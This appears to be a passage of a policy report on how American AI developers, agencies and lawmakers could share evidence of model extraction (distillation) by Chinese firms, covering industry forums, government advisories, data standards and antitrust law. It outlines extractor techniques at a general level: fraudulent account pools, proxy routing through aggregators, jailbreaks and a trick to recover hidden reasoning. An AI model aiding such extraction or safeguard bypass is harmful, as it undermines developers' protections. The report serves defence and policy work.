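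Other measures work poorly unless several companies adopt them. Anthropic initially gave a preview of its Mythos model only to trusted partners, which also made the model harder to distil. Just Security discusses whether such limited releases could delay Chinese developers. But if several American companies have comparable models, access to any one of them could be enough for distillation. A developer that is alone in limiting access therefore loses sales and may gain little protection.

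The same article claims that American companies "are not collaborating" to stop extraction. This is consistent with Meserole's account if it refers to joint countermeasures within the Forum, but it is wrong about cooperation in general, because OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information on distillation through the Forum. Just Security later acknowledges that limited collaboration takes place and that the Forum has organised several information-sharing efforts.

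The article is not neutral on this point. Its writers' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors of a bill that would protect such cooperation, and the case for the bill is stronger if companies appear to be doing nothing. The evidence from Bloomberg and Meserole supports a more modest claim, that the companies share some information for detection but have not planned a common response.

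### Results on the five tests

| Test | What is known about the Forum's arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | Members signed an agreement, and the Forum has published the permitted uses | Pass |
| Named operator | The Forum runs the channel, but may or may not check what passes through it | Pass |
| Defined data | Three broad categories, with no published list of fields | Partial |
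| Routine channel | Members have a private channel, but its frequency of use is unknown | Pass, on the Forum's account |
| Outlasts one incident | The agreement dates from March 2025 and was still in force in June 2026 | Pass |

The Forum therefore runs a standing mechanism for sharing information about threats to advanced AI models. It is less clear that this works as a standing mechanism for sharing evidence of extraction. The main difficulty is the third test, because "threats" could cover anything from a single address to a general warning. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that Just Security cites, has suggested a more useful list of what to share about distillation, including account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. The Forum's confidential terms may contain a similar list.

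It is also unclear whether the Forum meets the fourth test. Members have a channel that they could use every day, but they may still share evidence of extraction ad hoc, with a company raising a case only when it considers the evidence worth a legal review. This seems likelier than a routine flow of account data, because Bloomberg's sources and Meserole both said legal caution was holding back the exchange. Members may have become less cautious since June, but the Forum has announced no such change.

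### Who is outside

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and as of September 2026 the Forum listed no announcement of new members since then. According to Just Security, the members do not include SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, or any startups or smaller companies. SpaceXAI is one of the four American developers whose models the NSA, CISA and FBI named as sources for extraction. No independent aggregator is a member either.

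In its February update, the Frontier Model Forum said it planned to test voluntary information sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May it was still working on this. As of September, its publications list included nothing newer on information sharing, though an outside company could have joined a trial without public notice.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three members also hoped to launch a separate organisation for safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares it to FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Such a body could in principle require its members to exchange extraction signals, but its planned role is to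 set safety standards rather than pass on evidence, and its three founders already belong to the Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrow approach in its May brief by arguing that companies will stop sharing if they fear that regulators, litigants or competitors will use what they disclose. A narrow scope also spares recipients many irrelevant reports and puts the people who build defences in direct contact. Meserole adds in his written testimony that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up new institutions. He runs one of the existing institutions, so he has an interest in recommending this, but the risk of leaks does grow with every company that joins.

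The objection is that extractors can move to a company outside the group. Suppose seven developers offer models good enough to train a student model, and six of them share evidence so effectively that extracting from them becomes impractical. The extractor can then collect all the outputs it needs from the seventh, so the group may delay the student model only by the time it takes the extractor to switch.

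This objection is stronger the better the seventh model is. An extractor that has to switch from the best teacher model to a worse one loses something, and a small startup's model may not be worth copying at all. By this reasoning, SpaceXAI's absence is a bigger weakness than the absence of most smaller developers. The absence of aggregators may be even more serious, because aggregators pass requests to the members' own models and may know who the customer is.

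The Forum could reduce this weakness by sending outsiders only confirmed network addresses and short descriptions of new techniques, without admitting everyone to the full exchange. The February update already includes a plan to give a wider group of companies some tools that are too sensitive to publish. An aggregator could search for 40 addresses the same afternoon it received them, but the public brief on distillation contains nothing it could search for.

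## What government programmes and standards provide

A government can reach the companies that the Forum leaves out, including SpaceXAI and the aggregators, without waiting for the Forum's members to admit them. Since January 2025, American agencies have written guidance on reporting AI threats, promised to help companies coordinate against extraction, and published findings about Chinese campaigns. Only the guidance is known to describe where evidence goes and what an agency does with it, but CISA wrote it for AI-related cyber threats in general.

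### The collaboration playbook

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, less than a week before Donald Trump returned to office. It developed the playbook with the FBI, the NSA and companies including five of the Forum's six members, according to CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing*. CISA ran the work through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with private firms.

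The playbook gives companies a checklist for reporting an incident or a vulnerability. Reports go to a central hub, where CISA combines them with other information, checks them, adds context, and decides whether they call for defensive action. Every step is voluntary for companies.

This process would suit evidence that stays useful for some time, such as a prompt that makes a model write out hidden reasoning. CISA could confirm that the prompt works, find out which other models it affects and warn their developers, including companies that have never dealt with one another. The process would probably be too slow for proxy addresses, and the sender can't be sure that CISA will pass anything on.

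CISA's playbook excludes several safety subjects, including risks to human life and health, so the Forum's argument that a student model may lack its teacher's safeguards would not bring extraction within its scope. A developer would do better to report the fraudulent accounts or the bypassed safeguard. OpenAI reported its September findings through government channels, which may have included the hub, but it is not publicly known whether the hub has handled any evidence of extraction.

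### The proposed AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more specialised body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It would share information about AI security threats among critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance.

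That purpose only partly covers extraction. An electricity company needs to know about attacks on the AI systems it uses, but it does not need a list of accounts that copied Claude's answers. An AI-ISAC could set up a separate group for model developers, although the plan does not describe one. The AI-ISAC would also differ from the usual ISAC, which the companies in a sector set up and run themselves.

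There was still no sign of a working AI-ISAC in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI urged AI companies to share intelligence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the agencies did not say who should bring the companies together. If the AI-ISAC had been accepting members, the agencies would presumably have directed companies to it. SecureWorld also wrote that competing laboratories had no established mechanism for such sharing, which overlooks the Forum.

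### The White House memo of April 2026

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo about extraction on 23 April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to copy American models. He also promised that the administration would share information about these campaigns with American developers, help companies coordinate against them, help develop best practices, and explore ways to hold the extractors accountable. The first two promises could have led to a standing mechanism if an agency had set one up.

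Uren, writing on the legal site Lawfare, thought the promises reasonable but inadequate. They reminded him of the measures the US government used during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and he considers those measures ineffective. He expected Chinese laboratories to put all their effort into getting around any new measures because the technology is so valuable to them.

He considered export restrictions on advanced chips the government's most effective tool, and his main complaint was that Kratsios did not mention them. As evidence of their effectiveness, he cited DeepSeek, which significantly delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, then returned to Nvidia's. He suspected the omission was political, because Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in just over two weeks.

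Evidence sharing can be worthwhile even if it only makes extraction slower and more expensive, though Uren may well be right that the memo would not stop it. Chip restrictions don't help a provider identify which accounts to examine. They may even make distillation more attractive, because a laboratory short of chips has more reason to use a competitor's answers instead of its own experiments. Uren himself calls the two approaches complementary.

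The administration's first steps after the memo were diplomatic. The State Department told its posts abroad to raise extraction with their host governments and sent Beijing a formal protest, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". In June, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

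Companies saw less progress on coordination. Six weeks after the memo, Meserole was still asking Congress for clearer guidance on what the Forum's members could tell one another. The administration did more to keep its promise to share information. SecureWorld notes that the agencies' September advisory refers to a White House memorandum on adversarial distillation, NSTM-4. This is probably the April memo, which would make the advisory part of the administration's response to it.

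### What the September advisory contains

The NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A on 8 September 2026. They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) over millions of exchanges. These totals are much vaguer than Anthropic's count of over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. The advisory is more specific about which models each company used.

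| Company | Period given | American models named | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from all four developers | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 or earlier | 18, from all four developers | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Coding, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving its M2 model |
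| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic functions in Step 4 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning |

Some of the advisory's evidence comes from the companies themselves. The agencies report that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had published in February. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The advisory is therefore not fully independent support for what Anthropic reported.

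The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse StepFun of using four Claude models, but Anthropic did not name the company in its September report. According to SecureWorld, StepFun pooled employees' accounts and spread the work evenly among them. The agencies may have learned this through intelligence work or from a provider's private report. Either way, they told other providers about a company that Anthropic had not publicly accused.

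The advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period, in August and at the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, but that wouldn't explain why the list includes models released after mid-2025.

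The list for Moonshot has problems too. It names one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so distilling it is not obviously unauthorised. One guess is that the agencies copied the list from someone else's records, which would explain the duplicate.

These mistakes show why a provider should check government evidence before acting on it, but they don't refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic support with their own observations. The operator of a shared database could correct such mistakes the same day, whereas people who have downloaded an advisory may never see a corrected version.

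The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. That is a fair criticism of how people have used the figure, but the agencies offer no estimate of their own, as SecureWorld notes, so their argument doesn't show how much DeepSeek saved.

They are more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* distinguishes awareness from direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. CyberScoop went further, reporting that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice.

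### A call for sharing, but no channel

One of the agencies' three immediate recommendations is to "establish cross-organization intelligence sharing". They want companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and the wider response to include allied nations. According to Help Net Security, they suggest exchanging evidence such as internet addresses, domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns.

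That is a useful start on defining the data, but the agencies do not name an operator or describe the legal protection participants would have. A developer that agrees with the advisory still has to decide whom to contact. The advisory itself only provides information from the government to everyone else.

Existing networks can spread such a document quickly. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) relayed it to the water industry within two days. Water utilities can do very little about extraction, though. The aggregators that carry extractors' requests could do much more, but it is unclear whether they have a comparable source of warnings.

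The agencies' advice on altering answers would make the quality of shared evidence especially important. A provider that suspects extraction can reduce the depth of the model's reasoning or switch the customer to a weaker model without notice. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as extraction.

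Sharing could multiply this harm. Suppose one provider mistakes a company's benchmark tests for extraction and sends the company's network address to four others. If they all act on the report without checking it, the company gets degraded answers from five providers and can't detect the problem by comparing them. If it were banned instead, the company would at least know that something had gone wrong and have a chance to appeal.

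### China's response

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by companies worldwide and accused the United States of trying to suppress competition. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to the country's own technological strength and called for more cooperation, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

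The Commerce Ministry also alleged a double standard, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. They probably do so on a large scale, but the ministry itself says China's open-source models are available to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell access to their leading models on terms that forbid competitors to train on the answers. Distillation can be legitimate, as the American agencies accept, but the ministry's comparison doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

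In a longer version of the statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry argues that some American AI companies are abusing dominant market positions by imposing unfair terms, including overly broad geographic restrictions. This argument has some force against a complaint about geography alone, since a student in Shanghai who pays a proxy for help with an essay also breaks Anthropic's rules. But it does not justify tricks for recovering Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides from customers everywhere.

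The ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in commercial activity on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. It threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. The threat could matter to a cloud company with customers or suppliers in China. Such a company might warn a competitor privately but refuse to join an exchange that the American government runs.

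The ministry does not answer the allegations about particular models in any of these accounts. The six accused companies did not respond to The Next Web's requests for comment.

### What the standards do

Providers that want to exchange evidence can build on existing standards. MITRE ATLAS provides names for attacks, STIX is a machine-readable format for recording evidence, TAXII is a protocol for delivering those records, and Traffic Light Protocol labels show how far recipients may share them.

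ATLAS organises attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how the attacker does it). ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how the agencies used ATLAS to follow a campaign from first access to a model through the removal of data.

The agencies found four practices that ATLAS does not yet include. SecureWorld describes them as follows:

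- Extractors get around regional restrictions and usage limits with pools of subscriptions bought in bulk.
- A central system sends their requests through different models and providers.
- Software automatically removes identifying details from the requests.
- The operators choose among the available routes by price and remaining quota.

All four concern how an extractor buys access and routes its requests. Evidence of these activities is also the most likely to be split among several companies. A cloud platform may see the subscriptions, an aggregator the routing, and a developer only the prompts. Until MITRE adds suitable entries, each company will have to describe these practices in its own words, which makes automatic comparison harder.

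Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) can hold the details that an ATLAS label leaves out. In a STIX record, the sender describes what to look for, such as an internet address, and states when the description became valid. The sender can also add an expiry date, which is useful for proxy addresses because they may soon belong to someone else. A recipient that finds the address in its own traffic can send back a second record, called a sighting, that includes the dates and the number of times the address appeared.

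TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) carries these records between computers. The operator puts them in a collection on a server, and each member's software checks for anything added since its last request. If the software checks every ten minutes, a new address can reach every member in about ten minutes without anyone sending an email. Most of the delay then comes from people deciding what to submit.

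Government agencies already use STIX to share indicators of ordinary hacking. For example, the October 2026 advisory *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK) comes with indicators in two downloadable STIX formats. Help Net Security also lists warning signs from the distillation advisory, but these are mostly patterns of behaviour, such as constant use without idle periods. A security team has to write its own searches for them and decide how much idle time is normal.

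The Traffic Light Protocol's AMBER label lets a recipient share information with people in its own organisation and with clients who need it. This is a risk when the recipient is a cloud platform, because its clients could include the extractor or a reseller that serves the extractor. AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation itself. Neither label covers whether the recipient may ban an account or alter the answers it receives, so the members would still need an agreement on permitted uses like the Forum's.

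### A sample shared record

The engineer in the earlier tax-law case found 600 accounts that share a few payment cards and send variants of one prompt. Her company's record might include the ATLAS label for model extraction, the dates of the activity, an expiry date one week away and the marking AMBER+STRICT. The company should also note whether it has confirmed the extraction or only suspects it.

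The table illustrates the evidence, using only invented values. Its fields come from the agencies' advisory and the list that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested.

| Field and example | Proposed by | Can another provider match it? | Does it identify a customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network origin: 40 internet addresses | Agencies and CNAS | Yes, exactly | Sometimes, if one home or firm uses the address |
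| Domain: a proxy seller's website | Agencies | Yes, exactly | Names the seller but not its users |
| Third-party service: one aggregator | Agencies | Yes, if both companies supply it | Names a business customer |
| Accounts: 600 account numbers | CNAS | No, other providers use different numbers | Yes |
| Payments: coded fingerprints of six cards | Agencies, as a warning sign | Yes, if both use the same coding method | Yes |
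| Behaviour and timing: active all day, with no gap over 20 minutes | Agencies and CNAS | Only as supporting evidence | Rarely |
| Query volume: 48,000 requests in a week | Agencies | Only as supporting evidence | No |
| Prompts: 100 similarity codes | CNAS | Yes, unless the operator rewords them heavily | Not directly, but they may reveal what a customer asked |

Suppose an aggregator receives this record and finds 50 accounts behind the 40 addresses. It compares the accounts' prompts with the similarity codes, and 14 accounts match. Five of the other 36 share a payment card with one of the 14. The aggregator now has 19 accounts to examine and can leave alone the remaining 31, whose owners may simply use the same proxy.

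The aggregator found the extra five through its own payment records, so it needed no card data from the sender. The sender's cards would help only if the operators had changed their addresses but kept the same cards. In that case, the two companies could use private set intersection, which compares the cards without exchanging the full lists.

The 600 account numbers are even easier to leave out, because sending them would put customers' privacy at risk and they match nothing at another provider. A sensible basic record would contain addresses, domains, prompt codes, timing, volume and the sender's level of confidence. The sender could share the rest if a recipient finds a match and needs more detail.

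STIX has standard objects for internet addresses, domains and user accounts. It has none for a payment card or a prompt to a language model, so providers would have to agree on an extension. They would also have to use the same method and settings for comparing prompts, because two companies that encode the same prompt differently would not find a match. A standards body could do this technical work for them.

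### Two bills in Congress

The AI Cyber Defense Act would give some of that work to NIST. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 22 October 2026, according to MeriTalk. NIST and industry would define AI distillation attacks, then write voluntary standards and best practices for detecting and preventing them. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

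An agreed definition would help with cases that the Forum's categories leave unclear, such as a properly registered customer who trains a competing model. Besides developers, the bill covers companies that sell access to AI systems or provide substantial computing infrastructure, which seems to include both cloud platforms and aggregators. It excludes companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

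The bill would also create an AI Cybersecurity Roundtable, which MeriTalk describes as working on the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure. It would not be a channel for evidence about extraction. NIST's standards could include a common record format, although the bill's summary does not mention one.

The bill's timetable is also loose. NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin talking to companies about protecting models. It would have to publish its standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for establishing them. Extractors who replace their proxies within hours would have changed their methods many times before the standards were published, so the standards would need to describe types of evidence that remain useful when methods change.

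H.R. 8283, another House bill, concerns the theft of AI models. Punishing a company for theft requires proof of what it did, but a provider trying to interrupt an extraction campaign may need only a reason to examine certain accounts. Even an effective law against model theft would therefore not give developers a quick way to exchange early signals.

### Programmes outside the United States

No other government is known to run an exchange for evidence of extraction. Allied agencies cooperate more visibly against ordinary hacking. Seven agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Spain co-authored the October advisory on Chinese hackers. The three agencies that published the distillation advisory a month earlier were all American, though they called for a response that included allied nations.

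The difference may reflect who is harmed. The four developers whose models the advisory names as sources are all American, and a breach of their terms is less obviously a security matter for Spain or Japan than an intrusion into a local network. Allied agencies could still provide useful evidence, because operators route their traffic through servers and household connections in many countries.

Some of their existing work is relevant. In April, according to Uren, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners warned that Chinese hackers were moving to large networks of hijacked routers and other household devices. Extractors use similar residential networks to hide their location. A list of such devices compiled to catch spies might also help a provider recognise suspicious accounts, although the devices' owners may themselves be legitimate customers.

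The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This gives a regulator some information about harm, but it does not provide for sharing evidence between developers. It is also not clear that copying a model's capabilities into a competitor's student model counts as a serious incident.

### Whether a government should run the exchange

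A government agency has some advantages that a group of companies can't easily match. It may learn from intelligence sources what happened inside a Chinese laboratory. It can invite SpaceXAI, cloud platforms and small aggregators to the same meeting, and it does not compete with any of them. It can also act against infrastructure. In 2024, American authorities used a court order to disrupt Raptor Train, a Chinese network of more than 60,000 hijacked devices at its peak, according to Uren.

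The intelligence may be hard to use, however. If an agency tells a provider that certain accounts belong to StepFun but can't reveal how it knows, the provider has to trust the agency or find its own proof. The inconsistent dates in the September advisory are a reason to look for proof. A government can reduce this problem by passing on leads, such as addresses, that a provider can check against its own records.

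Companies and their customers may also distrust the government agencies that receive the evidence. Customers may accept that OpenAI checks their accounts for fraud but object if the evidence goes to the NSA. Foreign customers would have particular reason to worry. A company may also fear that officials will use its reports to criticise its security or to regulate it. These concerns are much weaker when a record contains proxy addresses and prompt codes than when it contains names and conversations.

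An agency's aims may also conflict with a provider's wish to end a campaign quickly. An investigator trying to identify the people behind a set of accounts may want them left open. The Next Web observes that detailed public attribution of this kind often comes shortly before talk of sanctions. Evidence strong enough to support sanctions takes time to assemble, and other providers could use a warning based on weaker evidence long before then.

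Political priorities can change faster than the methods of extraction. CISA issued its playbook in the final days of one administration, and the next made separate plans for an AI-ISAC. Kratsios sent his memo shortly before a presidential visit to Beijing, and the agencies published their advisory before further planned talks with Xi. Officials might raise or drop the issue of extraction to suit those negotiations. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", AP reported. An official who believes the Chinese cannot get ahead may see little urgency in building an exchange.

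American agencies also have limited power over a transfer station that operates in China. They can ask another country to act against a proxy server on its territory, but the server's owner may move it before the request arrives. A provider that knows the server's address can block it at once. Companies should therefore share time-sensitive signals directly, or through an operator they all trust, while governments contribute leads and bring in companies missing from the exchange.

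The agencies could support the arrangement without running it. They could name an office to receive confirmed patterns from companies, publish indicators of extraction in STIX, as they do for hacking, and invite aggregators to test the sample record on one past campaign. The test would need a few engineers and a short written agreement, and it could begin long before Congress passes either bill.

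## What the law permits companies to share

Before a company sends such a record to a competitor, its lawyers will ask whether antitrust law allows it. Meserole told Congress that this question had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing detection. The law probably allows companies to share most of the record's fields. The risk comes mainly from what the companies then agree to do and what they reveal about their customers.

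### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

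The outcome of a case often depends on which standard the court applies. If an agreement is illegal per se, the plaintiff has to prove little more than that it exists. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff usually has to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market, and the defendants can respond by showing its benefits. Companies worry about private lawsuits as well as government enforcement, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

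Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanging price data is not illegal per se, and it named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors. Only a handful of companies sell the leading AI models, which counts against them, but they cannot learn each other's prices or release plans from a proxy's network address.

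### Four cases of rising risk

The engineer who found 600 accounts sending variants of a tax-law prompt could send the 40 network addresses behind them to three other developers. The antitrust risk would be very low if each recipient decided alone what to do. It would rise if she also shared how much the accounts spend each month.

She then discovers that a tutoring company controls most of the accounts, and shares its name. Sharing a customer's name is riskier, because competitors that know one another's customers can more easily divide them up. But the Supreme Court allowed a similar exchange in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Cement makers let contractors reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular job. Some contractors reserved cement for the same job from several makers and took more than they needed for it if the market price rose. The makers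 exchanged details of their contracts to catch these contractors. Extractors similarly spread their requests across several providers to hide the total.

Next, the four developers agree that if one bans a customer for extraction, all four will. Each may decide on its own to ban the tutoring company, and four separate decisions based on the same warning are not necessarily an agreement. But a shared promise to ban is an agreement, and it resembles the boycott that the Supreme Court condemned in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). In that case, dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, which had no patent or copyright protection. The Court added that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying had been a legal wrong.

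Courts have since limited the per se rule mostly to boycotts by groups that have market power or control something a competitor needs. This narrower rule may not protect four developers who sell most of the best models, especially when the customer they cut off is building a competing model.

Finally, the four companies agree to offer their next models only to trusted partners for three months, so that extractors have less to copy. One company may do this alone, but a joint delay restricts output, and Just Security warns that courts could treat it as illegal per se. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* raises the same concern about agreements to slow AI development.

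A safety motive might not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may bar courts from ever accepting less competition in exchange for more safety.

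### What the agencies have told companies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, have long treated the exchange of technical evidence as safe under that law. In 2000, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to block a plan to exchange cybersecurity information, according to Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014). In April 2014, the two agencies gave companies in general a similar assurance, saying that "properly designed cyber threat information sharing is not likely to raise antitrust concerns", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock* (2014).

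Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the assurance in the 2014 statement covers technical material, such as indicators and threat signatures, as distinct from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. An extractor's network address easily counts as technical material, but its name is harder to classify because the extractor is also a customer.

The statement also has limited legal force. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) notes that the statement does not create a safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects specified conduct from liability. The statement explains how two federal agencies read the law, so a state or a banned customer could still sue, although a court might find the agencies' view persuasive.

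In December 2024, the FTC and DOJ withdrew their more general guidance, the 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented.

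The withdrawal of the guidelines probably removed little protection for the leading AI developers. The guidelines' best-known feature was a "safety zone" for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would almost certainly have exceeded that limit. They did lose an official explanation of how the agencies weigh benefits against harms, and small developers may have lost real protection. The withdrawal did not affect the 2014 statement.

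The agencies began work on a replacement on 23 February 2026. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* lists information and data sharing among the subjects they wanted advice on. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the agencies had issued nothing by July.

Officials have since commented on AI companies but settled little. In April, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the exchange between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He declined to discuss it specifically and neither approved it nor warned against it, saying that this was "something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that in September the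 administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. No updated version is known to have appeared by the start of December.

Without waiting for general guidance, a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a particular plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, too long for urgent collaboration. That delay is a problem if engineers need an answer during an extraction campaign. But members of a standing mechanism would exchange the same fields every week, so they could submit the sample record once and rely on the answer for as long as they kept to those fields.

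### Whether the 2015 Act covers extraction

Congress went further than the agencies in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange indicators of cyber threats with one another and with the government. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the Act's protections, including an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information given to the government, and precedence over state law. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.

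These protections apply only if extraction is a "cybersecurity threat". The Act defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact the security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity" of the system or the information on it. The definition excludes "any action that solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer licensing agreement.

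On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover ordinary extraction. The extractor sends a question and receives the answer that the provider sells. The system keeps working, nobody alters any data, and no other customer's information leaks. The extractor's only wrongdoing is using the answers in a way the contract forbids. Just Security argues that the Act does not cover current AI risks. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of the bill he sponsors, likewise finds no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats.

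On a broader reading, the Act covers at least some extraction. Hidden reasoning is confidential information on the provider's system, and an extractor who tricks the model into revealing it has defeated a safeguard. The words "solely" and "consumer" also narrow the exclusion. A company that buys API access under a business contract is not obviously a consumer, and an operator who registers thousands of accounts under false identities has done more than breach a term of service. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that the Act's existing language could cover relevant research shared between AI laboratories, though he recommends that Congress add an express exemption.

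The broader reading seems right for the trick that recovered Claude's reasoning, and reasonable for networks of fraudulent accounts. It is weak for a properly registered, paying business that trains a competing model on the answers it receives. No court is known to have ruled on any of these situations. A cautious lawyer might therefore approve sharing a warning about a bypassed safeguard but withhold one about a paying customer, even though both describe extraction.

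Even where the exemption applies, the Act does not permit companies to organize boycotts or to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Companies could safely share an address or a description of a bypass, and perhaps the name of one suspect, but they could not safely agree to block a customer or delay a model's release.

Companies also can't count on the Act remaining in force. It was due to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed that autumn and again early in 2026, and Senator Rand Paul's free speech concerns are the main obstacle to a longer renewal. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

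The House has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked negotiators on 1 November to keep this provision. The Senate had not yet begun floor debate on its own version. The House bill would also add a definition of AI to the Act, but in MeriTalk's account it addresses the use of AI for cybersecurity and does not mention extraction.

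### Whether distillation is unlawful at all

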